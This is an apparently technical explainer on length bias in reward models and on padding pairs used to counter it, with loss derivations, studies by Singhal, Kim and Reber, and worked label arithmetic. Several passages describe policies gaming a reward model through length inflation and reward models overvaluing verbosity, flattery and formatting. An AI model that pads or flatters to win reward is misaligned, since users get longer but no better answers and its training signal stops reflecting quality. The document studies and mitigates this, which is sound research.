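# Padding and length-controlled data augmentation against verbosity bias in reward models

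## How reward models come to pay for length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher when their content is no better. A reward model, usually a language model with a small numerical output layer, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the response's quality. Developers use that score to train chat assistants. If it rises with length, an assistant trained on it learns to write longer responses, and users have to read restatements and caveats they don't need.

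One way to reduce a reward model's preference for length is to change its training data. In padding, the simplest kind of length-controlled data augmentation, developers add examples in which a response is longer but its content is the same, so that length alone no longer raises the score. Whether padding is the right remedy depends on how the reward model came to prefer longer responses.

### From comparisons to scores

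Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as better. The labels come from different sources, as the three datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) show. In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, the labels are based on upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful, so the pairs needed no separate labeling.

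A pair contains an ordering but no score. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

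$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the model had ranked the two in the wrong order. The loss has no term for helpfulness or accuracy, so any feature of the text that helps predict which response was chosen will lower it, even if that feature isn't why the response was chosen.

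### What happens to the score afterwards

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. There are three common ways to make it score well under the reward model.

Best-of-N sampling does not train the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Any length bias in the reward model immediately affects which response is chosen, because the candidates answer the same question and often differ little except in wording and length.

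Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

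Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs, with a loss of the same shape as Bradley–Terry:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Basic DPO needs no reward model, because the preference pairs can come straight from human labels, but developers often use a reward model to do the labelling. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had a policy write five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those two. The reward model is no longer used when the policy trains, but any length bias it had remains in the labels.

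### Where length comes in

In the same work, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. The chosen response was the longer one in roughly 60% of those pairs, so a model that ignored the prompt and picked the response with more tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) would be right about 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, such a model does best by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher, since $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60$. This lowers its loss from 0.693, the value when it scores both responses equally, to 0.673. The gain is small, but it is available on every topic and requires no understanding of the question.

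Human preference data still favors longer responses. In the pool of human preference pairs that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines, annotators preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of cases and the longer one in just under 60%, with the rest tied in length. Raters may not be aware of this preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities people say they value with the answers they rate highly. Response length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, though the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings.

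Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 model outputs with a standard reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. They also give an example of the result, in which the user asks for a sentence using the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine." The model they started from wrote one. After PPO, the model instead wrote a sentence about car repairs and added the proverb as a second sentence, making the answer longer but arguably not what the user asked for.

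Singhal and colleagues did the more thorough diagnosis, with 7-billion-parameter Llama models in the three settings described above. Their main figures were these:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on evaluation pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length among responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
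| Share of PPO's reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first three rows are related. The longer response was preferred in under 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet after training, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several epochs. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model was learning little from them. The pairs on which it became confident were mostly those where the longer response had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one had. The model seems to have learned much of what it did from a small set of easy examples that favored the longer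 response, which may be why balancing the lengths in the data barely reduced the correlation on RLCD.

For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses of the starting model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average reward within each bucket. If the policy had learned to write better answers of a given length, reward would have risen within buckets. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 points and the within-bucket gain was 0.02, so nearly all of the gain came from a shift to longer responses. The within-bucket share of 2.0% is less reliable than it looks because responses had grown so much that the two models shared few buckets. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15.1%, which is still a small share. Stack looks better partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length and had little room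 to grow.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. The policy did about as well as with the learned reward. The judges were simulated annotators built on language models, which may favor length themselves, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons. They suspect the KL penalty makes the difference by discouraging repetition, so that a policy that has to reach a certain length does so by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate of length-only training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment shows that these reward models added very little to what training for length alone achieved, not that length is worthless.

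### Why ordinary pairs cannot settle the matter

It would be easy to conclude that the labels are wrong and annotators are suckers for long answers. But longer answers often do contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 judge responses and found that detailed versions beat the originals, which in turn beat concise versions. The amount of information in a response, which they estimated by its conditional entropy, rose with its word count. Then they pasted the same answer three times in a row. That triples the length and adds no information, and the result lost to the single copy more often than not. For that judge, at least, length on its own was not what won. (Pasting is a crude form of padding that any judge would notice. Smoother filler might do better.)

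When quality and length rise together, preference data cannot show which of them annotators rewarded. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which length always tracks quality. Let $S$ be the difference in quality between two responses and $A$ the difference in length, and suppose the first response wins with probability $\sigma(aS + bA)$. If $A = kS$, this probability becomes $\sigma((a + bk)S)$, so the labels determine only the sum $a + bk$. No amount of data would then show whether annotators ignored length ($b = 0$) or partly rewarded it. Real data are less extreme, since the shorter response wins about 40% of the time. But using those data to separate the two effects would require a separate measure of quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to provide.

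For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare legal work products that a language model had written at several levels of quality. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the better document was also the longer one. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents so that each was longer than the better one by as much as it had previously been shorter, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. The share who chose the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. In a simple model where this change reverses only the effect of length, length accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original advantage. Yang and colleagues stop short of calling this bias, which is right because the content was not held constant. A model that has to write a longer memo may put more useful analysis into it.

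Padding is meant to make a response longer without changing its content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, explain this as the difference between observing and intervening. A longer response found among existing ones will usually also say something different. Deliberately lengthening a response while keeping its meaning fixed produces a comparison that hardly ever occurs in natural data. If the two versions, called a padded pair, get different scores, the difference must come from length or from something the rewriter changed by accident. Kim and colleagues also build length-fixed pairs, in which two responses of about equal length differ in content.

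### Correlation, causal effect and inflation

In the literature, "length bias" can mean a correlation between reward and length, a causal effect of length on reward, or the growth of a policy's responses during training. Evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

A positive correlation between length and reward means that longer responses in a given collection score higher on average. It depends on the collection as much as on the reward model. Singhal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72. *PIKA* (2025) reports a much weaker one of 0.31, with the longest of five candidates scoring highest for 30.8% of prompts, against the 20% expected by chance. Neither correlation measures how much of the reward was for length and how much was for what the extra words contained.

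The causal effect of length is the change in a reward model's score when a response becomes longer and nothing else changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimated this effect by having GPT-4o rewrite responses. GPT-4o also makes unrequested changes, such as fixing typos, so *RATE* rewrote each response twice and compared the two rewrites so that these changes would cancel out. For several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short responses gave much larger effects than comparing rewrites, and the paper suggests that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. The size and even the direction of the effect vary among current reward models. When *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) made correct math solutions wordier, an older model picked them over wrong answers far more often, while four newer models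 did so less often. The scores of one of those newer models still correlated positively with length on a general benchmark.

Length inflation occurs when a policy's average response grows during training without a matching gain in quality. A causal effect of length on reward makes inflation likely, but the amount depends on the KL penalty and on how much room the responses have to grow. Reber and colleagues say they do not know how the effect they measure carries over to a trained policy. Some growth is not inflation, since longer responses may contain more useful content.

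Responses can also grow longer when training involves no preference-trained reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the reward came from a written checklist. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them. Responses grew longer in these experiments too, and adding padded pairs to a reward model's training data would not have prevented it.

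## Writing a longer response with the same content

Making a padded pair means lengthening a response without adding content, and training a reward model takes thousands of such pairs. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the rewriting. From a collection of about 699,000 preference pairs, they kept those whose preferred response fell into a longer length class than the rejected one, leaving out the most lopsided pairs. They drew 50,000 at random from the remaining 225,358 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in several ways. This produced about 474,000 rewrites that should differ from the original only in length and about 471,000 that should differ only in content.

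Some of the 474,000 rewrites are shorter than the original, because GPT-4o-mini matched each one to the length of the competing response. It cut the preferred response to the length of the rejected one and padded the rejected response to the length of the preferred one.

### The edit operations

The simplest method is to add filler, which is phrases or sentences that help the text flow but carry no information about the subject. Kim and colleagues give the example of adding "It is important to note that" to the start of "Regular exercise is beneficial for health."

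Redundant phrases can also lengthen a sentence without changing its content. For example, "We are in the present moment" becomes "We are currently in the present moment." Each addition is short, so a rewriter who needs 40% more text from this operation has to put one into nearly every clause, which soon makes the writing stilted and legalistic.

Repeated sentences restate a point in new words, as in "She was happy to see her dog. Meeting her dog was a pleasant moment." This is subtler than pasting the same answer three times, as Hu and colleagues did, and closer to what chat assistants write. Of the six operations, this is the only one whose prompt doesn't tell the model to keep the meaning unchanged. The prompt tells it to repeat key points and reinforce the main idea, so the model could add new material.

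Paraphrasing changes the wording and sentence structure. For example, "Quantum mechanics studies the behavior of small particles" has eight words, and its paraphrase "The study of quantum mechanics focuses on how microscopic particles behave" has eleven. The extra length is a by-product, since a paraphrase can just as well be shorter than the original.

Format changes turn prose into a list, or academic writing into casual writing. Kim and colleagues tell GPT-4o-mini not to change the key claims, but then give it an example of a list that adds three. The original sentence only names speed, accuracy and scalability as key factors. The list version also describes what each factor does, such as "Ensures correctness" for accuracy.

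A list adds structure as well as length, and both tend to raise a reward model's score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) found that preference models picked the more structured version of a response 89.5% of the time. If a reward model scores a bulleted rewrite higher, the increase may be due more to the bullets than to the length.

The last operation combines the others. GPT-4o-mini writes three versions of a response, each with a different mix of filler, redundancy, repetition, paraphrase and reformatting. Combinations look more like real verbose answers than any single operation does, but they make it harder to trace a change in score to its cause.

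Kim and colleagues do not include an operation for adding caveats, such as a warning that results may vary or a suggestion to consult a professional. Chat assistants often add these, so a developer might want to include them in the padding. But some caveats give the reader new information, which the six operations above do not.

### Hitting a target length

Kim and colleagues use the same length instructions in all six prompts. They tell GPT-4o-mini to make the response 40% longer if it has to move to a longer class, or 40% shorter if it has to move to a shorter one, and they give a token range for the result. They also tell the model to revise the response further if the first attempt misses that range.

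The five classes, or bins, come from the quantiles of response length in the training data. The last column below follows from the other two by arithmetic:

| Length bin | Tokens | Shortest response that reaches the next bin by growing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Very Short | 1–41 | 30 tokens |
| Short | 41–98 | 70 tokens |
| Medium | 98–204 | 146 tokens |
| Long | 204–377 | 270 tokens |
| Very Long | 377–5,220 | (no longer bin) |

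The 40% figure and the bins sometimes conflict. A 100-token response that grows to 140 tokens is still Medium, and it would have to more than double to count as Long. In such cases, GPT-4o-mini cannot follow both instructions. Kim and colleagues can find rewrites in the wrong bin by counting tokens, but it is harder to check what the model added to reach the required length. It can add sixteen tokens with a stock phrase or two, but adding a hundred will probably lead it to introduce new material.

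The bins are also wide. Kim and colleagues treat responses of 100 and 200 tokens as equally long because both are Medium, so a length-fixed pair can contain one response twice as long as the other. The last bin is the widest, with an upper limit of 5,220 tokens, but only about 5.6% of the responses in the data exceed 512 tokens.

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a response longer "but change *nothing* else." They set no target length, so the amount of padding depended on the model.

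### One answer, padded four ways

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and gets this answer:

> Put the egg in boiling water for ten minutes, then move it to a bowl of cold water. The yolk will be firm. For a softer yolk, take the egg out after only seven minutes.

If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the answer has 40 tokens, near the top of the Very Short bin. Growth of 40% means 16 more, for a total of 56, which is Short. Each of these additions has exactly 16:

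| Kind of padding | Added text | Total tokens | Does the reader learn anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | Here is what you need to know. It is important to follow these steps. | 56 | No |
| Repetition | In short, ten minutes gives a firm yolk and seven minutes a softer one. | 56 | No, though the summary may help someone who skimmed |
| General caveat | Results may vary, and you may want to check other sources before you start. | 56 | No |
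| Specific caveat | These times may be too short if you live very high up in the mountains. | 56 | Yes |

Filler is the clearest case of adding length without making a response more useful. Repetition also adds no facts, but it can make a response slightly more useful. The repetition here puts both times in one sentence, which a cook with the pot already on the stove might prefer.

The two caveats have the same length and similar wording, including the word "may." Some readers would learn from the specific caveat that the recipe's times are wrong for them, whereas the general caveat would fit under any recipe. A rewriter told to add a caveat could write either one, and a token count would not distinguish them.

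### When a caveat is content

One way to sort caveats is to ask whether the sentence would fit equally well under an answer to a different question. This separates "Results may vary," which would fit, from the sentence about mountains. The test works for warnings and conditions but not for statements of confidence, because "I'm not entirely sure" fits under any answer and can still be the most useful sentence in the response.

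Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model should treat such a statement. They compare a plain answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think." Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the added uncertainty. A reward model that can tell right from wrong on the task should then score them in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

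Adding a hedge should never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one. How filler should affect the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. This difference is a good reason to count a statement of confidence as content, and it also means that no single rule for which version should win works for every pair.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. Hedging makes a response longer but tends to lower its score, so a developer who measures length bias on pairs padded with hedges could find little or none, even in a model that rewards length.

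A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" is informative only if the writer uses it selectively, for answers that are more likely to be wrong. A script that adds it to every tenth response does so regardless of whether the answer is likely to be wrong. A reward model trained to score the padded and original versions equally would learn to ignore hedges, even in honest responses, where they are informative. A length penalty can also discourage hedging, because hedges make a response longer. It seems safest to leave statements of confidence out of the padding and use only caveats that would fit any answer.

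### Rewrites that add facts

Language models often add new content when lengthening a response, even if the prompt forbids it. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a ten-word answer saying that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds several details: it mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, attributes the stronger muscles to resistance training, and describes the lower stress as a drop in cortisol.

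The style changed as well. "Strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification," although Bharadwaj and colleagues study jargon as a separate bias. The longer version also adds a hedge, saying people "may experience" the benefits where the original states that exercise improves health. If a reward model scored this version higher, the cause could be length, information or technical vocabulary. That makes it a poor illustration of an edit that changes only length, though it is a single example and may not be typical of their data.

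Kim and colleagues' sample rewrites stray less from the original content. They start from a short answer about a musician's albums that opens with "You're right." The filler version opens with "You're absolutely right," and the redundant-phrase version makes the same sort of change. This hardly alters the facts, but it makes the response more agreeable, and reward models can also overvalue flattery. The repeated-sentence version strays further by claiming that the musician's sales show his "enduring popularity and influence." The prompt for this operation is the one with no rule about keeping the meaning.

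In Fein and colleagues' test with math problems, the additions were larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved each problem up to 100 times, and the researchers picked a correct solution and an incorrect one. They then had the model make the correct solution more verbose, which increased its average length from 171 words to 477. Filler alone is unlikely to make a solution to a grade-school problem almost three times as long. Some of the extra 306 words probably explain steps that the short version skipped, and a student might want those explanations.

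This does little harm for Fein and colleagues' purpose, because a correct solution should rank above a wrong one with or without the extra explanation. But the same rewrite would make a poor padded pair, because a reward model trained to treat the two correct versions as equal would learn that explaining the steps adds no value.

### Checking that the content stayed fixed

Kim and colleagues added an automatic check. They trained a classifier, based on the small language model all-mpnet-base-v2, to estimate from a prompt and two responses the probability that the responses mean the same thing. They kept length-only rewrites in the dataset if that probability was at least 0.5, and content rewrites if it was lower.

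The classifier removed between 1,000 and 2,000 of the 474,000 length-only rewrites, or less than half a percent. (The paper's text and table give slightly different totals.) It removed about 5,000 of the 471,000 content rewrites, roughly 1%.

The high pass rate mostly shows that the classifier learned to recognize which kind of prompt had produced a rewrite, though GPT-4o-mini may also have done nearly perfect work. Kim and colleagues labeled every length-only rewrite as equivalent and every content rewrite as different, without having a person judge whether the two responses meant the same thing. They trained the classifier on 95% of those pairs and then ran it on the same collection. A length-only rewrite that had picked up a new claim would still have been labeled equivalent in training.

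The classifier may not have needed the text, because comparing the two lengths could separate most of the pairs. A length-only rewrite belongs in a different length bin from its original, while a content rewrite belongs in the same one.

Some of the labels are doubtful in the other direction. In Kim and colleagues' example of removing necessary details, the original text describes a new smartphone that came out after delays and extensive testing, with a better camera and a faster processor. The rewrite leaves out the delays but otherwise says much the same. It is still labeled as having a different meaning because it is a content rewrite.

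The classifier also can't fully check long responses, because its input is limited to 512 tokens for the prompt and both responses together. Two 300-token responses don't fit, so anything new in the part that gets cut off, such as an extra closing paragraph, goes unchecked.

### Rewriting both members of the pair

RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, measures the effect of length by comparing two rewrites, which is meant to ensure that the rewriter's mistakes appear in both. The rewriter first lengthens the original response, then shortens the lengthened version.

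Suppose the true effect of the extra length on the score is $\lambda$. Let $e_1$ be the effect of everything else the rewriter changed in the first pass, and $e_2$ the effect of all such changes still present after the second. Then

$$r(\text{long rewrite}) - r(\text{original}) = \lambda + e_1$$

$$r(\text{long rewrite}) - r(\text{short rewrite}) = \lambda + e_1 - e_2$$

The first comparison mixes the effect of length with the effects of the rewriter's other changes. RATE uses the second comparison, in which those other effects cancel if they are the same for both rewrites.

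Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with a feature that should not matter, whether a text starts with a vowel. They added typos to the texts that did. One of these texts scored −7.6. The rewriter made it start with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

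The example works because a typo, once fixed, stays fixed. But if GPT-4o adds the point about cortisol when it lengthens the answer and cuts it when it shortens the answer again, only the long version contains that fact. Then $e_1$ includes the fact's value and $e_2$ does not, so that value ends up in the estimate of $\lambda$. If the shorter version keeps the fact, its value is in both terms and cancels. RATE therefore handles stray corrections and changes of tone better than new information, which is the main danger in padding.

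Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting for their tests and had people judge 100 of the length pairs, with three raters per pair. The raters showed a clear preference in 89 pairs and favored the longer version in about a third of those. The longer responses would probably have won more often if they had contained much that people wanted to know. But the raters often disagreed. Their reported agreement rate was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features in the study, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. The judgments are reasonable evidence that the padding did not improve the responses, but they do not show that the content was identical.

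Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote their training examples only once, so those examples lack the protection that RATE gives their tests. Cost is probably not the obstacle to a second rewrite. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice each. At that rate, rewriting all 474,000 of Kim and colleagues' length-only edits twice would cost a little over $1,100, or more if the texts are longer.

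### Separating length from information

None of these checks measures how much a reward model should raise its score when extra text adds new information. Without that comparison, a half-point rise after padding is hard to interpret. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) includes a test that provides this comparison. The paper introduces a score for how much new and relevant information a dialogue contains, and the test was meant to show that the score didn't merely reflect word count.

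Their score works on sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector $z$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The sentence then adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \alpha\, z^{\top} J^{-1} z\right)$$

to the total. The weight $\alpha$ grows with the sentence's similarity to the question, so irrelevant sentences add almost nothing. The matrix $J$ records which directions of meaning earlier sentences have covered. When a sentence goes over the same ground again, $J$ is already large in that direction and the gain is smaller.

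To test the score, He and colleagues took 100 prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored model responses, and added three kinds of text. Irrelevant padding came from responses to unrelated prompts. Redundant padding repeated parts of the response itself. For the third kind, they took relevant material from other responses to the same prompt. The amounts were the same each time, from a quarter of the response's original length to twice that length. With their default embedding model, the score rose by these percentages:

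| Added text, relative to the original length | Irrelevant | Redundant | New and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.8% | 0.5% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 times | 0.8% | 0.7% | 39.6% |
| 1 times | 0.8% | 0.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 times | 1.2% | 0.8% | 122.5% |

Tripling a response's length through repetition raised its score by less than 1%, while adding the same number of tokens of new, relevant text more than doubled the score.

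The figures for redundant text are lower than the formula suggests. With the default settings, a sentence of moderate relevance ($\alpha = 2$, with an embedding of length 1) adds 0.55 the first time and 0.26 the second, so repeating a whole response should raise the total by far more than 1%. Perhaps the code discards exact duplicates before it computes the score. If so, the result is weak evidence about reworded repetition, which is the kind that Kim and colleagues' prompts produce.

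The design is useful whatever the explanation, because a developer could test a reward model with the same redundant, irrelevant, and new and relevant additions. If all three raise the score by similar amounts, the model is rewarding length. If only the new and relevant text raises it, the increase is justified. Irrelevant text, such as a paragraph about tax law in an answer about eggs, makes a response worse, so a good reward model should lower the score. The redundant addition is the closest of the three to a padded pair, and the new and relevant one shows how large a justified increase would be.

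He and colleagues' score could also help screen padded pairs, without training a classifier on doubtful labels. If the score barely changes when a response gets longer, the rewriter probably added no new topic. It would likely catch added topics such as cortisol and jogging, but it is less reliable for small changes in meaning. When He and colleagues replaced a correct name in a sentence with a wrong one, the score's default settings rated the correct sentence higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score would probably also miss a rewrite that changes "improves" to "may improve".

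## What label a padded pair should carry

A person or an automated judge labels an ordinary preference pair by comparing its two responses. Nobody has compared a response with its padded version, so the developer has to decide which should win, if either. Researchers have made this decision in several ways, and each teaches the reward model something different about length.

If the padding adds nothing, the obvious label is a tie, which sets the target probability to one half. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes tied rewrites among the training pairs it tests. A developer who thinks padding makes a response worse can mark the padded version as the loser.

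Bharadwaj and colleagues take an ordinary preference pair, pad the rejected response and keep the label, so the chosen response is still marked as the better one. They never compare a response with its own padded version.

Kim and colleagues relabel pairs using a reference reward model. Suppose the model ranks a long response A above a shorter response B. They cut A to about B's length and run the comparison again. If B now ranks higher, they mark B as the winner. They also add length-fixed pairs, in which A beats a version of itself that is about as long but meant to have worse content.

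### The tie loss and its gradient

Let $\Delta$ be the padded version's score minus the original's, and let $q$ be the target probability that the padded version wins. The Bradley–Terry loss for such a pair, and its slope, are

$$L_q(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL_q}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q$$

A tie has $q = \tfrac12$ and a losing label has $q = 0$, which gives

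$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$$

$$L_{\text{lose}} = -\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{lose}}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

Training lowers $\Delta$ when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

| Padded score minus original score | Gradient with a tie label | Gradient when the padded version loses |
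|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| −5 | −0.49 | 0.007 |

The tie loss is lowest when the two versions have equal scores. If the reward model already scores the padded version lower than the original, the gradient changes sign and training brings the scores back together. If the padded version is labeled the loser, the gradient shrinks as its score falls further below the original's but never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap.

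The two losses differ by a simple term:

$$L_{\text{lose}}(\Delta) = L_{\text{tie}}(\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

Labeling the padded version as the loser is therefore equivalent to labeling the pair a tie and adding a penalty proportional to the padded version's score.

Srivastava and colleagues add the tie loss to the ordinary preference loss with a weight of 1, so a tied pair counts as much as any other. (Their printed formula has one minus sign too many, which would drive tied responses apart. They explain that the aim is a difference near zero, so this is presumably a slip.)

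Discarding added pairs that the reward model already predicts well is a common way to save computing time, but it can undo much of the benefit of ties. Liu and colleagues first trained a reward model without added pairs, then kept only the added pairs on which its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. For a tie, that means a prediction of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Since the gradient is the prediction minus the target, the filter removes every pair whose gradient is smaller than 0.2 in magnitude. If the reward model favored the longer version of a padded pair by 0.41 points, its prediction would be only 0.60 and the filter would discard the pair, so a small but consistent length preference could remain uncorrected.

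### A reward model that sees only length

Suppose a reward model can measure only length, and every pair has the same length gap. It then learns one number, the length coefficient $b$, which is how many more points it gives the longer response. If longer responses win 60% of the natural pairs, the best fit is $b = \ln(0.60/0.40) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ points, as calculated earlier.

Adding one tied padded pair for every natural pair, with the same length gap, lowers the average target for the longer response to $(0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55$. The coefficient falls to $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, which leaves half of the length preference in place. More ties reduce it further but cannot remove it, because averaging 0.60 with any number of 0.50s gives a result above 0.50. With nine ties for every natural pair, the coefficient is still 0.04.

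If the padded versions are labeled as losing instead, adding as many padded pairs as there are original pairs lowers the average target to 0.30 and the coefficient to $\ln(0.30/0.70) \approx -0.85$. The reward model's bias toward shorter responses is then about twice as strong as its original bias toward longer ones.

Somewhere between no padded losers and an equal number, the bias cancels. With one padded loser for every five natural pairs, the longer response wins three comparisons out of six, and the coefficient is exactly zero. Padded losers then make up one sixth of the data. For a dataset in which longer responses win a share $p$ of the natural pairs, the share of padded losers that cancels the bias is

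$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

This comes to 10% for the WebGPT pairs that Singhal and colleagues studied, where $p$ is 0.557, and 21% for RLCD, where $p$ is 0.631. A mixture that works for one dataset would overcorrect or undercorrect on the other.

The example also makes reward models look more predictable than they are. Its arithmetic implies a coefficient of zero when the data has no preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. Some of that correlation may come from better content in the longer responses. A developer who tunes the share of padded losers by counting wins should still test the resulting reward model for length bias before relying on the count.

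### Adding quality to the example

A reward model with access only to length would be useless. As in the proof by Liu and colleagues, suppose the score difference between the longer and the shorter response is $aS + bA$, where $S$ is the difference in quality and $A$ is the difference in length.

If the longer response is the better one in every natural pair, so that $S = A = 1$, the labels determine only the sum $a + b$, which is 0.41 if the longer response wins 60% of the time. In a padded pair the content is the same, so $S = 0$ and $A = 1$, and the score difference is just the length coefficient $b$. A tie label therefore requires $b = 0$, which leaves $a = 0.41$ and does not change the reward model's predictions on the natural pairs.

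Ties can therefore do more than the length-only example suggests. In that example, no single number could fit both the natural pairs and the ties, so the fit was a compromise. Once quality accounts for the natural preferences, the model can fit both without a compromise, and in principle one tied pair would be enough.

Labeling the padded response as the loser works badly in the same example, because the length coefficient $b$ keeps falling until training ends. Lowering $b$ always reduces the loss on the padded pairs, and raising $a$ by the same amount preserves the fit to the natural pairs. A model with $b = -5$ and $a = 5.41$ fits the natural pairs perfectly and the padded pairs better than a model with $b = 0$.

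In more realistic data, the longer response is sometimes the worse one. Suppose it is better in 70% of natural pairs and worse in the other 30%, and annotators pick the better response 75% of the time, whatever its length. Longer responses then win $0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 60\%$ of the pairs, as before, although nobody is rewarding length. With $S = 1$ when the longer response is better and $S = -1$ when it is worse, the best-fitting length coefficients are:

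| Training data | Reward model sees only length | Reward model sees length and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs only | 0.41 | 0 |
| One sixth of the data are ties | 0.34 | 0 |
| One sixth of the data are padded losers | 0 | −0.54 |

The share of padded losers that exactly cancels the bias in the first column creates a bias against length in the second. At −0.54, the reward model would give the shorter of two equally good responses a 63% chance of winning.

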